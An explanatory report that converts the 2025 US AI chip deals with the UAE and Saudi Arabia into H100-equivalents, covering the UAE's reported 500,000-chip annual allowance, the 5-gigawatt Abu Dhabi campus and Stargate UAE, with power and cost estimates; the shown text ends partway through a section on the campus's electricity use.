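# How much AI computing capacity the 2025 US chip deals would place in the Gulf

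## What was announced in May 2025 and how computing capacity is counted

In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf, the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips in quantities that earlier export rules had barred. Officials and companies announced the deals in chips per year, gigawatts of electrical power and dollars, so the figures must be converted to a common unit before they can be added or compared. Together they imply several million H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The export licences publicly known by late 2026 cover a small fraction of the implied total. The UAE can also receive chips beyond those licensed, because on 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the UAE government and certain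 companies from needing a licence for AI chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

The UAE deal centres on a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, which the US and UAE presidents unveiled on 15 May 2025, with 1 gigawatt to be built first. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names the Emirati company G42 as builder and several American companies as partners in running the site, but gives no number of chips. Press reports put the number at 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company and is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War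 in Iran*. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an early analysis of both deals, puts the Saudi deal at around 1 gigawatt, with a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. G42's Saudi counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom launched in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund.

### The H100-equivalent

The research group Epoch AI, in its database *AI Chip Sales*, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. "8-bit" means that each number in the calculation takes up eight binary digits. Epoch AI chose that format because the major AI laboratories now widely use it both to train models and to run them. The formula for a single chip is:

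*H100e per chip = peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion*

Nvidia's data sheets often list a chip's speed "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the rated speed by skipping some of the zeros in a model. The H100's rate with sparsity is 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice its dense rate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates halves the sparse figure because, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most of the largest training runs do not use sparsity. Dividing a new chip's sparse rate by the H100's dense rate gives twice the correct ratio.

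| Chip (year of first shipments) | Peak dense 8-bit operations per second | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 trillion | 0.3 | about 0.9 kW | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 trillion | 1.0 | about 1.5 kW | 3.35 TB/s |
| GB200, GB300 (2024–25) | 5,000 trillion | 2.5 | about 2 kW | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin (2026) | 17,500 trillion | 8.8 | 2.5–3.6 kW | 19.2 TB/s |

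The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 5,000 trillion per chip after halving to get the dense rate. It gives a GB300 rack the same rating. Some suppliers' tables, such as the cloud company Verda's, list 4,500 trillion for the GB200, which would make the chip worth 2.3 H100e. That figure is the rating of the B200, the same processor sold outside the GB200 system. Nvidia marks its 8-bit figure for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as already dense, so it needs no halving.

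IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Per chip, it is always well above the chip's own rating, because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network links. The A100 and H100 entries start from the maximum draw of Nvidia's eight-chip servers (6.5 and 10.2 kilowatts) and add the 14% that Epoch AI allows for equipment outside the servers.

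The 2 kilowatts for Blackwell is a round working figure and is probably a little low for the GB300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists that chip's power rating as 1,400 watts. Multiplying this by 1.74, Epoch AI's combined allowance for server and site equipment, gives about 2.4 kilowatts.

The range of power per chip is even wider for Rubin. Nvidia advertises 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each, but doesn't state whether the 100 megawatts includes cooling. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud vendor CUDO Compute, lists 190 to 230 kilowatts for a 72-chip rack, which is 3.0 to 3.6 kilowatts per chip with the same 14% added. Nvidia's figure therefore seems to require racks to run below their rated power.

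### From chips or from power

When an announcement contains a number of chips, the conversion takes one step:

*H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip*

When it contains only electrical power, the number of chips has to come out of the power first:

*H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip*

A data centre with 100,000 GB300s and 200 megawatts of IT power has the same estimated capacity whether it is calculated from chips or from power. The chip count gives 100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 H100e. The power figure gives 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 100,000 chips, which is also 250,000 H100e. The second result doesn't independently confirm the first, because 2 kilowatts is 200 megawatts divided by 100,000 chips. The ratio is still a useful check when a company has published both a chip count and a power figure. A ratio far from 2 kilowatts per chip is a sign that one of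 the figures does not mean what it appears to mean.

Converting dollar figures into computing capacity takes a further step and gives the loosest estimates. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. At that rate, $10 billion pays for roughly 0.26 gigawatts, or 130,000 Blackwell chips, if it also covers land and buildings, and about 190,000 chips if it all goes on computing equipment. The sites in Epoch AI's database are mostly American, and costs in the Gulf may differ.

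### What moves the result

Nvidia sells Blackwell processors mainly in modules it calls superchips, each with one ordinary processor and two AI processors (GPUs). Both "chip" and "GB300" can refer to the whole module or to one GPU in it. If the 100,000 GB300s in the example were modules, they would contain 200,000 GPUs, equal 500,000 H100e and need about 400 megawatts of power. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who speak of, say, 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean GPUs.

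A count can also be too high, because each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, which are sometimes counted separately. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates treats this as three million, since Huang was counting dies. The names of the Rubin racks have the same ambiguity. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on data-centre hardware, records that Nvidia first called the rack NVL144 and then went back to NVL72, with no change in the hardware. From here on, "chip" means one GPU.

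Power figures are ambiguous too, since a developer may quote IT power or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that facility power at full load is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, and 1.4 times for everyone else. For a site in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates about 2 gigawatts of facility power, because summers are hot and the cooling system uses extra electricity to save water. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh is unlikely to have a much lower ratio of facility power to IT power.

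If the example's 200 megawatts were facility power, the site would hold about 83,000 chips at a ratio of 1.2 and 71,000 at 1.4, and the total would fall to between 180,000 and 210,000 H100e. It would fall below 150,000 with the ratio of 1.4 and the higher allowance of 2.4 kilowatts per GB300. The Commerce Department's press release on the Abu Dhabi campus refers only to "5GW of capacity", so the largest number in either deal is uncertain to the same degree.

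The generation of chip matters more than any of this once a project runs past 2026. The same 200 megawatts filled with Rubin chips would come to about 710,000 H100e at Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, or about 490,000 at 3.6 kilowatts. That is two to three times the Blackwell figure. A gigawatt target for 2030 therefore has no fixed value in H100e, and converting it requires guessing which chips the project's owners will buy and when.

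Precision is the easiest of these choices to abuse. Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, and manufacturers often advertise that rate because it is the highest. A GB300 performs 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so comparing this rate with the H100's 8-bit rate makes one GB300 worth 7.6 H100s, and the 100,000 chips in the example count as 760,000 H100s. That number is fair for someone whose model runs just as well at 4 bits, but it is not comparable with figures based on 8-bit rates.

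Epoch AI argues that the choice of number format seldom matters, because a chip's speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as long. This holds for the step from 16 to 8 bits on Blackwell, but not on Rubin, which performs 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and more than four times that at 8. A Rubin chip is therefore worth about four H100s measured at 16 bits, but nearly nine at 8 bits. The 8-bit rate also depends on whether the numbers are floating-point or integers. The GB300 is fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but Nvidia removed most of its capacity for 8-bit integers, and by Verda's figures it processes them at less than a tenth of the H100's rate. The H100e convention uses whichever 8-bit rate is higher.

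### Why peak speed misleads for serving models

Peak operations per second is the maximum rate at which a chip can do arithmetic, which is only part of its work. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limiting factor. Serving, or running a finished model for users, often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. This matters for the Gulf because the Commerce Department presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a place from which American companies would serve nearly half the world's population.

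A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. At 8-bit precision, each parameter takes up one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so serving a single user takes about two operations per byte read. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which means it can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Serving a single user therefore leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

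Operators mitigate this by serving many users in a batch, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each user. A batch of 64 raises the work to about 128 operations per byte, still less than a quarter of the peak. Arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 users. Long conversations add to the data the chip must read, because each user has a store of intermediate results, known as the KV cache, which cannot be shared between users as the parameters are.

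The H200, a revision of the H100, is the clearest example. It has the same 8-bit rate as the H100, so it counts as 1.0 H100e, but its memory is 43% faster and much larger. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* cites an Nvidia test in which the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Two fleets with the same H100e could therefore differ almost twofold in speed on a job like that.

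Gholami and co-authors found that chips' arithmetic speed roughly tripled every two years while memory speed grew about 1.6-fold, according to the cloud marketplace Akash Network. By memory bandwidth alone, an A100 is worth 0.6 of an H100, twice its H100e figure, and a Rubin chip is worth 5.7 H100s, about two thirds of its H100e figure. A Blackwell chip is worth almost the same by either measure, with 2.4 by bandwidth and 2.5 in H100e.

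Epoch AI's latest measurements, however, suggest that H100e understates how much serving a modern fleet can do. In November 2026 it introduced an Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as a comparison that takes in memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster links are a likely part of the reason. A large model has to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, and Nvidia's Blackwell racks join 72 of them where H100 servers join eight. The H100e totals for the Gulf are a reasonable guide to how large a model one could train there. But because the chips are mostly Blackwell, they could probably serve more agents than older hardware with the same H100e total.

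### Stock, flow and the distance from announcement to use

Figures for computing capacity can measure either a stock or a flow, even when they use the same unit. A stock is the capacity that exists at a given date, such as the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A flow is the capacity a buyer or country adds over a period, such as Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 2 million H100e.

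Just Security estimates that the 5-gigawatt campus could house up to 2.5 million B200 chips, which equals five years of the UAE's reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year. Adding the two figures would probably count the same chips twice, because the allowance is an annual flow and the campus figure is the total stock once the site is full. Epoch AI estimates that the new capacity sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so the campus will be a good deal smaller relative to world capacity when it is finished than it would have been in 2025.

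Capacity figures also differ in whether they count chips that have been announced, licensed, delivered or put into operation. An announced quantity may be a target, an order or, as with the UAE's allowance, a ceiling. A licensed quantity is what the Commerce Department has permitted a named exporter to ship to a named recipient, who may take it up slowly or never. Delivered chips have reached the country, but they can't run until they are in racks with power and cooling. Epoch AI's sales database counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running, and its data-centre estimates assume about three months from sale to use. The wait may be longer in a country where the data centres are still being built. Running capacity is also a maximum, since Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates that large AI sites consume on average 60 to 80% of the power they could draw.

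For the UAE, the first of these steps took about a year. The country's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Until summer 2026, licences limited deliveries, so the licensed total was the most that could lawfully have arrived.

The July 2026 rule removed that limit for the most important buyers. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), AI chips can be shipped without a licence if the recipient and every end user are UAE government agencies or companies on an approved list. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names the Emirati company G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, along with American companies including Amazon, Apple and xAI. The two Emirati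 companies lose this status after 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies by then or are approved again. Other companies in the UAE still need licences, and the rule does not cover Saudi Arabia. Published licences therefore still set an upper limit on the chips Saudi Arabia's Humain could have received, but they omit any chips that G42 and the American companies in Abu Dhabi have imported without a licence since July.

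## The UAE's allowance of 500,000 chips a year

The figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from two news reports published during negotiations over the deal. On 13 May 2025, Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips on the market each year until 2027. G42 would get one fifth, and US companies building data centres in the country would get the rest. The reporters cited anonymous people familiar with the talks and wrote that the deal could still change.

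Within two days, Reuters reported the same annual number and split, with 100,000 chips a year for G42. Its story, as carried by Malay Mail, cited two anonymous sources, who said the agreement would start in 2025 and run at least through 2027, possibly until 2030. One of them said that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. Bloomberg and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the matching reports are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

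The proposed allowance may also have changed during the talks. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* reports that negotiators had earlier discussed up to 100,000 chips a year for the whole country. G42's share of the later 500,000 is also 100,000, so PC Gamer may have confused the two figures.

### What the governments have published

The main official documents on the deal give its size in gigawatts, not chips. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* repeats the 1- and 5-gigawatt figures for the Abu Dhabi campus but contains no chip count. Reuters reported at the time that the White House and Commerce Department statements did not mention greater access to advanced chips (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, KSL). The UAE Embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which covers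 events up to July 2026, has no annual chip figure either.

The Commerce Department issued the first Nvidia licences under the deal in autumn 2025, but a US official declined to specify the value of the shipments, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025) still attributed the 500,000-chip figure to Reuters' May report.

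The July 2026 rule is the closest thing to a confirmation. In the Federal Register, the Commerce Department describes licence-free access for approved buyers as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework, but sets no quantity. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the rule, also mentions no annual count. Freifeld, reporting on the rule for Reuters, put the 2025 agreement at "hundreds of thousands" of chips.

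The department has been more open about Qatar. In November 2026 it announced approval for 300,000 advanced chips, with up to 200,000 going to American-owned data centres, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). It may have kept the UAE's number private, or the final agreement may not contain one. Press reports consistently say that a draft allowed 500,000, and the calculations below assume that figure.

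### Conversion to H100e

At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, a full year's allowance is 500,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100e. Three full years, from 2025 to 2027, would bring 1.5 million chips, or 3.75 million H100e, and six years, to 2030, would bring 3 million chips, or 7.5 million H100e.

Those totals assume the UAE buys nothing newer than Blackwell. Reuters' sources said the numbers were for the most advanced processors, and a working group would define "advanced" later. As of May 2025, Reuters noted, that could mean Blackwell or Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes the allowance as covering Blackwell for now, with Rubin and its successor, Feynman, in later years. If the count stays fixed while the chips improve, a year's allowance of Rubin chips equals 500,000 × 8.8 = 4.4 million H100e, or 3.5 times a year's allowance of Blackwell chips.

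| Chips supplied under the full allowance | Total by end of 2027 | Total by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell throughout | 3.75 million H100e | 7.5 million H100e |
| Rubin from 2028 | 3.75 million H100e | 17 million H100e |
| Half Rubin in 2027, all Rubin afterwards | 5.3 million H100e | 18.5 million H100e |
| Rubin from 2027 | 6.9 million H100e | 20.1 million H100e |

Switching to Rubin in 2027 therefore multiplies the six-year total by 2.7. Feynman chips before 2030 would presumably raise it further.

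Much of the increase comes from Rubin's unusually high 8-bit rate. At 16 bits, a Rubin chip is worth about four H100s, so the last row's six-year total falls from 20.1 million to about 10.5 million H100s. Measured by memory bandwidth, the total is about 14 million. The all-Blackwell total of 7.5 million hardly changes under any of these measures, so it is more reliable, though it is probably too low if the deal runs to 2030 at full volume.

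Just Security describes the allowance as "the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips" a year, which could mean a fixed amount of computing power. In that case, the move to Rubin would add no capacity, because the UAE would receive fewer chips. Bloomberg and Reuters, however, both reported a number of chips.

### Bloomberg's figure for G42

Hawkins and colleagues also reported a number already in H100s. Over the lifetime of the deal, their sources said, G42 could buy computing power equal to 1 to 1.5 million H100s. This offers a way to test what the sources meant by a "chip" and how long they expected the deal to last. G42's share is 100,000 chips a year, so:

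*G42's total H100e = 100,000 × number of years × H100e per chip*

The total falls between 1 and 1.5 million only if the number of years multiplied by the H100e per chip is between 10 and 15. Three years of Blackwell chips gives 7.5, which is too low, and six years gives 15, the top of the range.

| Period | Chips for G42 | Type of chip | Total | Within 1–1.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–27 | 300,000 | Blackwell | 0.75 million H100e | No, too low |
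| 2025–27 | 300,000 | Blackwell, then Rubin in 2027 | 1.4 million H100e | Yes |
| 2025–28 | 400,000 | Blackwell | 1.0 million H100e | Yes, at the bottom |
| 2025–30 | 600,000 | Blackwell | 1.5 million H100e | Yes, at the top |
| 2025–30 | 600,000 | Blackwell, then Rubin from 2027 | 4.0 million H100e | No, far too high |

Two explanations fit the range well. One is a deal of four to six years with only Blackwell chips, which reproduces both ends of the range but lasts longer than the deal Bloomberg described. The other keeps Bloomberg's end date of 2027 and has Rubin chips make up at least 40% of G42's purchases that year. As of late 2026, a six-year deal with Rubin chips in the last four years looks most realistic, but it fits the range worst. Either Bloomberg's sources did not expect the deal to last that long or they left out the faster Rubin chips.

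The figure of 1 to 1.5 million H100e could also come from two to three years of purchases at 5 H100e per chip. A Blackwell "chip" is worth 5 H100e if the word means a module with two GPUs, or if someone divided its speed with sparsity by the H100's speed without it. If the sources were counting modules, the whole allowance would be a million GPUs a year, and every total given here would double. Nothing else in the reporting suggests that they were, and Reuters' source spoke of graphics processing units. The sparsity mistake would inflate the H100e figure but not the chip count.

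Bloomberg and Reuters both compared G42's share with what the Biden administration's rules would have permitted. Bloomberg's sources said it was around four times G42's limit, which implies a limit of roughly 250,000 to 375,000 H100e. Reuters put the increase at three to four times what the UAE as a whole could have received. Three years of Blackwell chips, at 0.75 million H100e, would be only two to three times the limit implied by Bloomberg's figures. This too suggests that the people briefing reporters were assuming a longer deal or faster chips.

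### Power, money and Nvidia's output

At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, each year's full allowance needs 1 gigawatt of IT power, or 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts at the grid connection. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) uses the same ratio of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, also used this ratio in an estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus that The National (2025) quoted.

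The UAE would therefore have to add about a gigawatt of AI data centres every year to run all the chips it was allowed to import. The embassy expects the first 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus to come online in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 Blackwell chips if the figure is IT power, and for about 180,000 to 210,000 if it is facility power. US companies could put chips elsewhere in the country, but those sites would need power too.

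The gap looks wider by 2030. Six years of Blackwell chips would require 6 gigawatts of IT power in the UAE alone. In May 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast somewhat more than 6 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity for the whole Middle East by 2030, though it saw room for more (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*). Rubin chips each draw more power than Blackwell chips. A full year of them would need 1.25 to 1.8 gigawatts, and six years of chips with Rubin from 2027 would need 7 to 9 gigawatts. A lack of power would therefore probably keep the UAE well below the table's limit of 20 million H100e.

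Money is a weaker constraint. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a year's allowance of Blackwell chips would cost about $26 billion installed, or $52,000 per chip. Land, buildings and power equipment would bring the total to $38 billion. Three years' allowance would cost about $114 billion and six years' about $228 billion, if Rubin chips cost the same as Blackwell chips.

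The few published deal values are roughly in line with this. Patel and colleagues put 500 megawatts of AMD equipment for Saudi Arabia at about $10 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt. The Commerce Department valued the Qatar deal at "tens of billions of dollars", according to the WSJ. At Epoch AI's rates, 300,000 Blackwell chips would cost $16 billion for the equipment alone and $23 billion with the buildings. The WSJ's wording could also mean that the value covers only the chips going to Qatar's state-owned AI company. That company would get at least 100,000 chips. If it got exactly 100,000, the price would be $200,000 or more per chip, compared with Epoch AI's equipment rate of about $53,000.

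US companies would pay for most of the UAE's chips. Their 400,000 chips a year would cost around $30 billion, including data centres. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $800 billion, so the $30 billion would be less than 4% of it. G42's share would cost $7.6 billion a year.

The White House said that the UAE had also committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching a gigawatt a year would take another $38 billion annually, some of which other investors could provide. The UAE's broader pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years averages $140 billion a year, which on paper is enough to include this spending. The condition did affect timing. According to The Star, the first licences came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest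 an equal amount in the United States.

Nvidia could supply the chips, but they would be a noticeable share of its output. It shipped about three million Blackwell chips between the first deliveries in 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of Jensen Huang's figures. A yearly allowance of 500,000 is a sixth of that. G42's 100,000 would be about 3%, and the rest would go to US companies that are already among Nvidia's largest customers. If Nvidia's output keeps growing, a fixed allowance will take up a smaller share of it each year.

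### Two misreadings

The allowance is a limit, though news coverage has often treated it as an order. An October 2025 Tom's Hardware headline read "500,000 Blackwell GPUs coming to the Gulf region", although the article describes permission to buy *up to* 500,000 a year. Patel and colleagues call the figure a "guaranteed import quota". The Bloomberg and Reuters reports mention no obligation on anyone to buy the chips or on Nvidia to sell them, and until July 2026 every shipment needed a licence. The National, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commerce Department left G42 out of the first batch of licences. The department's next approval for the UAE was for up to 35,000 chips, or 7% of one year's allowance.

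The difference is large enough to make a forecast wrong. In May 2025 SemiAnalysis' model projected that G42 alone would order hundreds of thousands of GPUs for 2026, more than the 100,000 a year reserved for it in the draft and several times what it had a licence to import at the start of that year. Some of the orders may have been for other countries, since G42's cloud business also runs chips in the United States and has planned sites in Europe.

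The other misreading is that the 500,000 chips are H100s. Powers writes that G42 received permission to import 500,000 H100 chips a year. Reuters' sources were describing the most advanced processors, which by then meant Blackwell or better, so counting them as H100s understates the UAE's allowance by 60%, at 0.5 million H100e instead of 1.25 million. Powers also assigns the whole allowance to G42 instead of a fifth. The first error lowers G42's figure and the second raises it, and the result is twice its reported share of 250,000 H100e a year. The confusion was easy to make because Bloomberg used the H100 as a unit in an article that also called it Nvidia's "current best offering".

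### The late start and unused allowance

The draft allowance was to begin in 2025, but the UAE received almost nothing under the deal that year. In September 2025 Business Standard described the chip deal as still pending, with details unsettled. Licences followed that autumn, but the first chips did not come until May 2026.

The totals depend considerably on whether the UAE can carry unused allowance over to later years. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported whether it can, and the Commerce Department's framework text and the July 2026 rule do not address the question.

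If unused allowance lapses, the UAE has lost its entire 2025 allowance. With Blackwell chips, that would lower the most it could import by the end of 2027 from 3.75 million H100e to 2.5 million, and by 2030 from 7.5 million to 6.25 million.

If the unused allowance carries over, the three-year total is still 1.5 million chips, but the UAE would have to import them in the 20 months between May 2026 and the end of 2027, a rate of 900,000 a year. It would also need 3 gigawatts of IT power ready by the end of that period, and construction would almost certainly fall behind.

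A delay could increase the computing power the UAE ends up with. Half a million chips bought in 2025 would have been Blackwells, worth 1.25 million H100e, while the same number of Rubin chips bought in 2027 would be worth 4.4 million. If the UAE buys Rubin chips from 2027, carrying over its unused allowance would raise the ceiling for the end of that year from 6.9 million to about 10 million H100e. Moving the three-year period to 2026–28 would have the same effect a year later.

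Carry-over may no longer matter for the buyers that the July 2026 rule exempts from licensing. The Commerce Department also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The framework's unpublished terms might still include an annual ceiling, but the rule has no mechanism for counting chips against one. If G42 lost its exemption in April 2027, the department would again decide how many chips the company could import, and any unpublished ceiling could again limit its purchases.

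## The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and Stargate UAE

The largest site planned for chips imported under the allowance is the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus outside Abu Dhabi. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building a 1-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Its first 200 megawatts, in two buildings, were expected to go live in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* from May 2025. Each figure includes the smaller ones, so adding them would double-count capacity.

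The 5-gigawatt figure is older than the US deal. In January 2025, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the World Economic Forum that the UAE needed at least 5 gigawatts of data centres to serve the region, according to Petroleum Economist.

Sources use "first phase" for different amounts of capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce used it for the full gigawatt. Khazna uses it for 200 megawatts, the first of Stargate UAE's five phases, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes officials who put it at 500 megawatts, the same amount the UAE embassy expected to open in 2026. The officials gave no breakdown, and the two buildings known to be under construction total less than half that amount. Microsoft is also adding 200 megawatts in the UAE through Khazna, according to Chambers' legal guide *Power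 Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), so "200 megawatts" can refer to either of two projects.

The reported cost of about $30 billion is much more plausible for the 1-gigawatt cluster than for the 5-gigawatt campus. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives it as the cost of a "5-gigawatt Stargate UAE", about 50% more than the first estimates. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, however, 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster.

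### Conversion to H100e

If the first 200 megawatts is IT power, it would run 100,000 Blackwell chips, or 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives almost the same figure, 253,000. The New Arab reported in May 2025 that the site would probably open with 100,000 Nvidia chips. If that number is right, the 200 megawatts is likely to be IT power, because as facility power it would leave only 1.4 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip, too little for a GB300. But 100,000 is also G42's reported share of the annual allowance, so the number may have come from the export talks rather than the building's design.

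Filled with Blackwell chips, the whole of Stargate UAE would hold 1.25 million H100e. Epoch AI projects 2.02 million, because it expects the cluster to reach 1 gigawatt only in early 2028, when newer chips will be available. A mix of 100,000 Blackwell chips and 200,000 Rubin chips gives almost exactly that total:

*100,000 × 2.53 + 200,000 × 8.84 = 2.02 million H100e*

This is probably close to what Epoch AI assumed. It implies 4 kilowatts for each Rubin chip, a little above the 2.5 to 3.6 kilowatts derived from Nvidia's and CUDO Compute's figures. It also implies 300,000 chips, exactly three years of G42's reported share. Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner of the chips and names OpenAI as the user.

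| Hardware assumed | First 200 MW | Stargate UAE (1 GW) | Whole campus (5 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, counting the figures as facility power | 0.18–0.21 million H100e | 0.9–1.0 million | 4.5–5.2 million |
| Blackwell, counting them as IT power | 0.25 million | 1.25 million | 6.25 million |
| Blackwell, then Rubin, as projected for early 2028 | 0.25 million | 2.0 million | 10 million |
| Rubin throughout, at 2.5–4 kW per chip | 0.4–0.7 million | 2.2–3.5 million | 11–18 million |
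| Hardware of 2029–30, as estimated in 2025 | no estimate | 2.5 million | 20 million |

### Why 5 gigawatts can mean 6 million or 20 million H100e

Published estimates of how much computing capacity the campus could hold differ more than threefold. Just Security estimated that it could fit 2.5 million B200 chips, equivalent to about 6 million H100e. Scaling up the density that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE gives about 10 million H100e. Epoch AI listed the campus at 20 million H100e in a 2025 table of planned AI clusters. That table was the basis for a ranking that placed the UAE second in the world.

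All of these estimates start from 5 gigawatts, so they differ because of the computing assumed per kilowatt. Just Security's figure implies a little over 1 H100e per kilowatt, Epoch AI's projection for 2028 implies 2, and its 2025 table implies 4. Most of the increase comes from assuming newer chips. Replacing Blackwell with Rubin changes the result by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, while treating the 5 gigawatts as IT power rather than facility power changes it by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

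The 20 million figure is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI called it a very rough estimate, based only on the campus's stated power and a planned completion date of 2030. The same table lists 2.5 million H100e for the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI then expected in 2029. At that density, the full 5-gigawatt campus would hold 12.5 million. Assuming completion in 2030 instead of 2029 therefore added 7.5 million H100e, more than Just Security's total.

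Reaching 20 million H100e would also take better chips than Rubin, because 5 gigawatts of Rubin chips comes to about 18 million H100e even at Nvidia's favourable figure of 2.5 kilowatts per chip. A campus built over several years will contain a mix of chip generations, starting with Blackwell in the first two buildings, unless the owners replace the early chips before the last building opens.

At 16-bit precision, most of the gap between the chip generations disappears. A campus full of Rubin chips would equal 5 to 8 million H100s, and one full of Blackwell chips about 6 million. For planning, about 10 million H100 equivalents is a reasonable central figure for 5 gigawatts finished around the end of the decade, but nobody has committed to buying the chips.

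The import allowance limits how quickly the campus could fill. Filling all 5 gigawatts with Blackwell chips would take the country's full allowance for five years, or until 2031 counting from the first deliveries. Rubin chips use more power each, so the campus would need 1.25 to 2 million of them, or two and a half to four years' allowance. Filling Stargate UAE alone with Blackwell chips would take G42's full share of the allowance for five years.

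### Electricity for the campus

The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and its data centres used about 3 TWh of that, or 2%, according to Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*. At full load all year, the campus would use:

*5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 43.8 TWh*

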